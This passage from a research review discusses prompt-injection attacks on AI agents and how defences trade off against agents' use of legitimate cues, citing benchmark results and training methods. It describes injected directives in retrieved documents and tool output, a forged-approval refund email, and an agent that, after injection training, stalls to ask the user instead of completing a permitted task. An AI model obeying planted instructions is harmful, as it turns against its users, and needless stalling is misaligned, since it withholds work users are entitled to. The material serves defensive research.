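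Mishra and colleagues built this distinction into an RL reward. The model is rewarded for keeping a correct answer despite invalid evidence or correcting a wrong answer after valid evidence, and penalized for abandoning a correct answer because of invalid evidence. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solving school mathematics problems, training reduced the success rate of attacks in retrieved documents from 65.5% to 6.1%. They also found that resistance depends on where the text appears. Among models trained to resist attacks in follow-up messages, the same attacks succeeded 18% of the time there and 53% of the time in retrieved documents.

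No published study appears to have measured observational neglect and prompt injection in the same agents. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) come closest in *No More, No Less*. They removed a necessary detail from each of 89 command-line tasks and placed it as a cue somewhere the agent would probably look, such as a code comment. They put an irrelevant directive, or distractor, next to the cue. In one task, the agent has to recover a damaged database. The cue explains the damage, and the distractor is an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version to a file.

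The table shows, as percentages, how often each model solved a task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks it could solve with full instructions, and how often it left a distractor alone after seeing it.

| Model | Used the cue | Resisted the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 72 | 52 |
| GLM-5 | 66 | 38 |
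| MiniMax-M2.7 | 66 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 63 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61 | 45 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57 | 34 |

If using observations and obeying them were the same tendency, models that used more cues would resist fewer distractors. The correlation between cue use and distractor resistance is 0.15 for all ten models and −0.27 without Opus 4.7, so the sample is too small to establish a general pattern. But Opus shows that one agent can both use cues and resist distractors well. GPT-5.5 carried out 73% of the irrelevant directives it saw, whereas the agents that Engländer and colleagues tested often left complete solutions unused.

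These figures are only indirect evidence about neglect. An agent can read the cue and still fail the task. The distractors were also harmless, so a model that followed them might still resist a malicious instruction.

Mavali and colleagues also tried six defences against prompt injection, and most of them suppressed the cues as well. One defence rewrites tool output before the agent reads it. It reduced the share of runs in which GPT-5.4 mini carried out distractors from 65% to 3%, but it also reduced the model's success rate from 36% to 1%.

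Training against prompt injection can cause a similar problem. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to change a password without further help from the user. The original model retrieves a verification code with its tools and completes the change. After such training, the model stops and asks the user for the code. They suggest that the training penalised the model for following directions in tool output and gave it little practice at acting on legitimate ones.

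Their alternative uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. The teacher reads a clean history $h$, while the model in training reads either the same history or a version with an attack inserted, $\tilde{h}$. Training minimises the difference between their next-token probabilities,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid h) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h')\big), \qquad h' \in \{h, \tilde{h}\}.$$

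Both versions contain the legitimate text, so the model learns to disregard only the attack. The table gives results in percent for Gemma-4-12B on AgentDyn, a benchmark that puts legitimate instructions and attacks in the same outside content.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 61.7 |
| SecAlign++, an earlier method | 1.0 | 45.6 |
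| RAISED | 1.6 | 60.0 |

An agent can therefore become much harder to hijack while remaining almost as able to act on legitimate text. But the attacks were written in advance, and an attacker who adapted to the defence might succeed more often. RAISED also preserves the original model's mistakes. If that model ignored a knife on the table, the trained model would learn to ignore it too.

Researchers have not yet run the opposite experiment of training an agent to neglect fewer observations and then attacking it. EVU would be a good candidate because the agent rewrites each observation into a summary of its beliefs. A planted command that entered the summary would look like the agent's own note on every later turn. But a summary that records only object locations might leave the command out.

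Some attacks contain no command. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. An agent will pay the refund if it simply believes the email. They argue that any fixed rule for such claims must either let some false ones through or block some true ones, because the agent lacks the evidence to tell them apart.

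By Bayes' rule, a sentence in a message saying that a refund was approved deserves little weight if a fraudster would be as likely as an honest employee to include it. A record of approvals that the sender can't edit deserves much more. If the agent checks that record, finds no approval and pays the refund anyway, it has neglected an observation.
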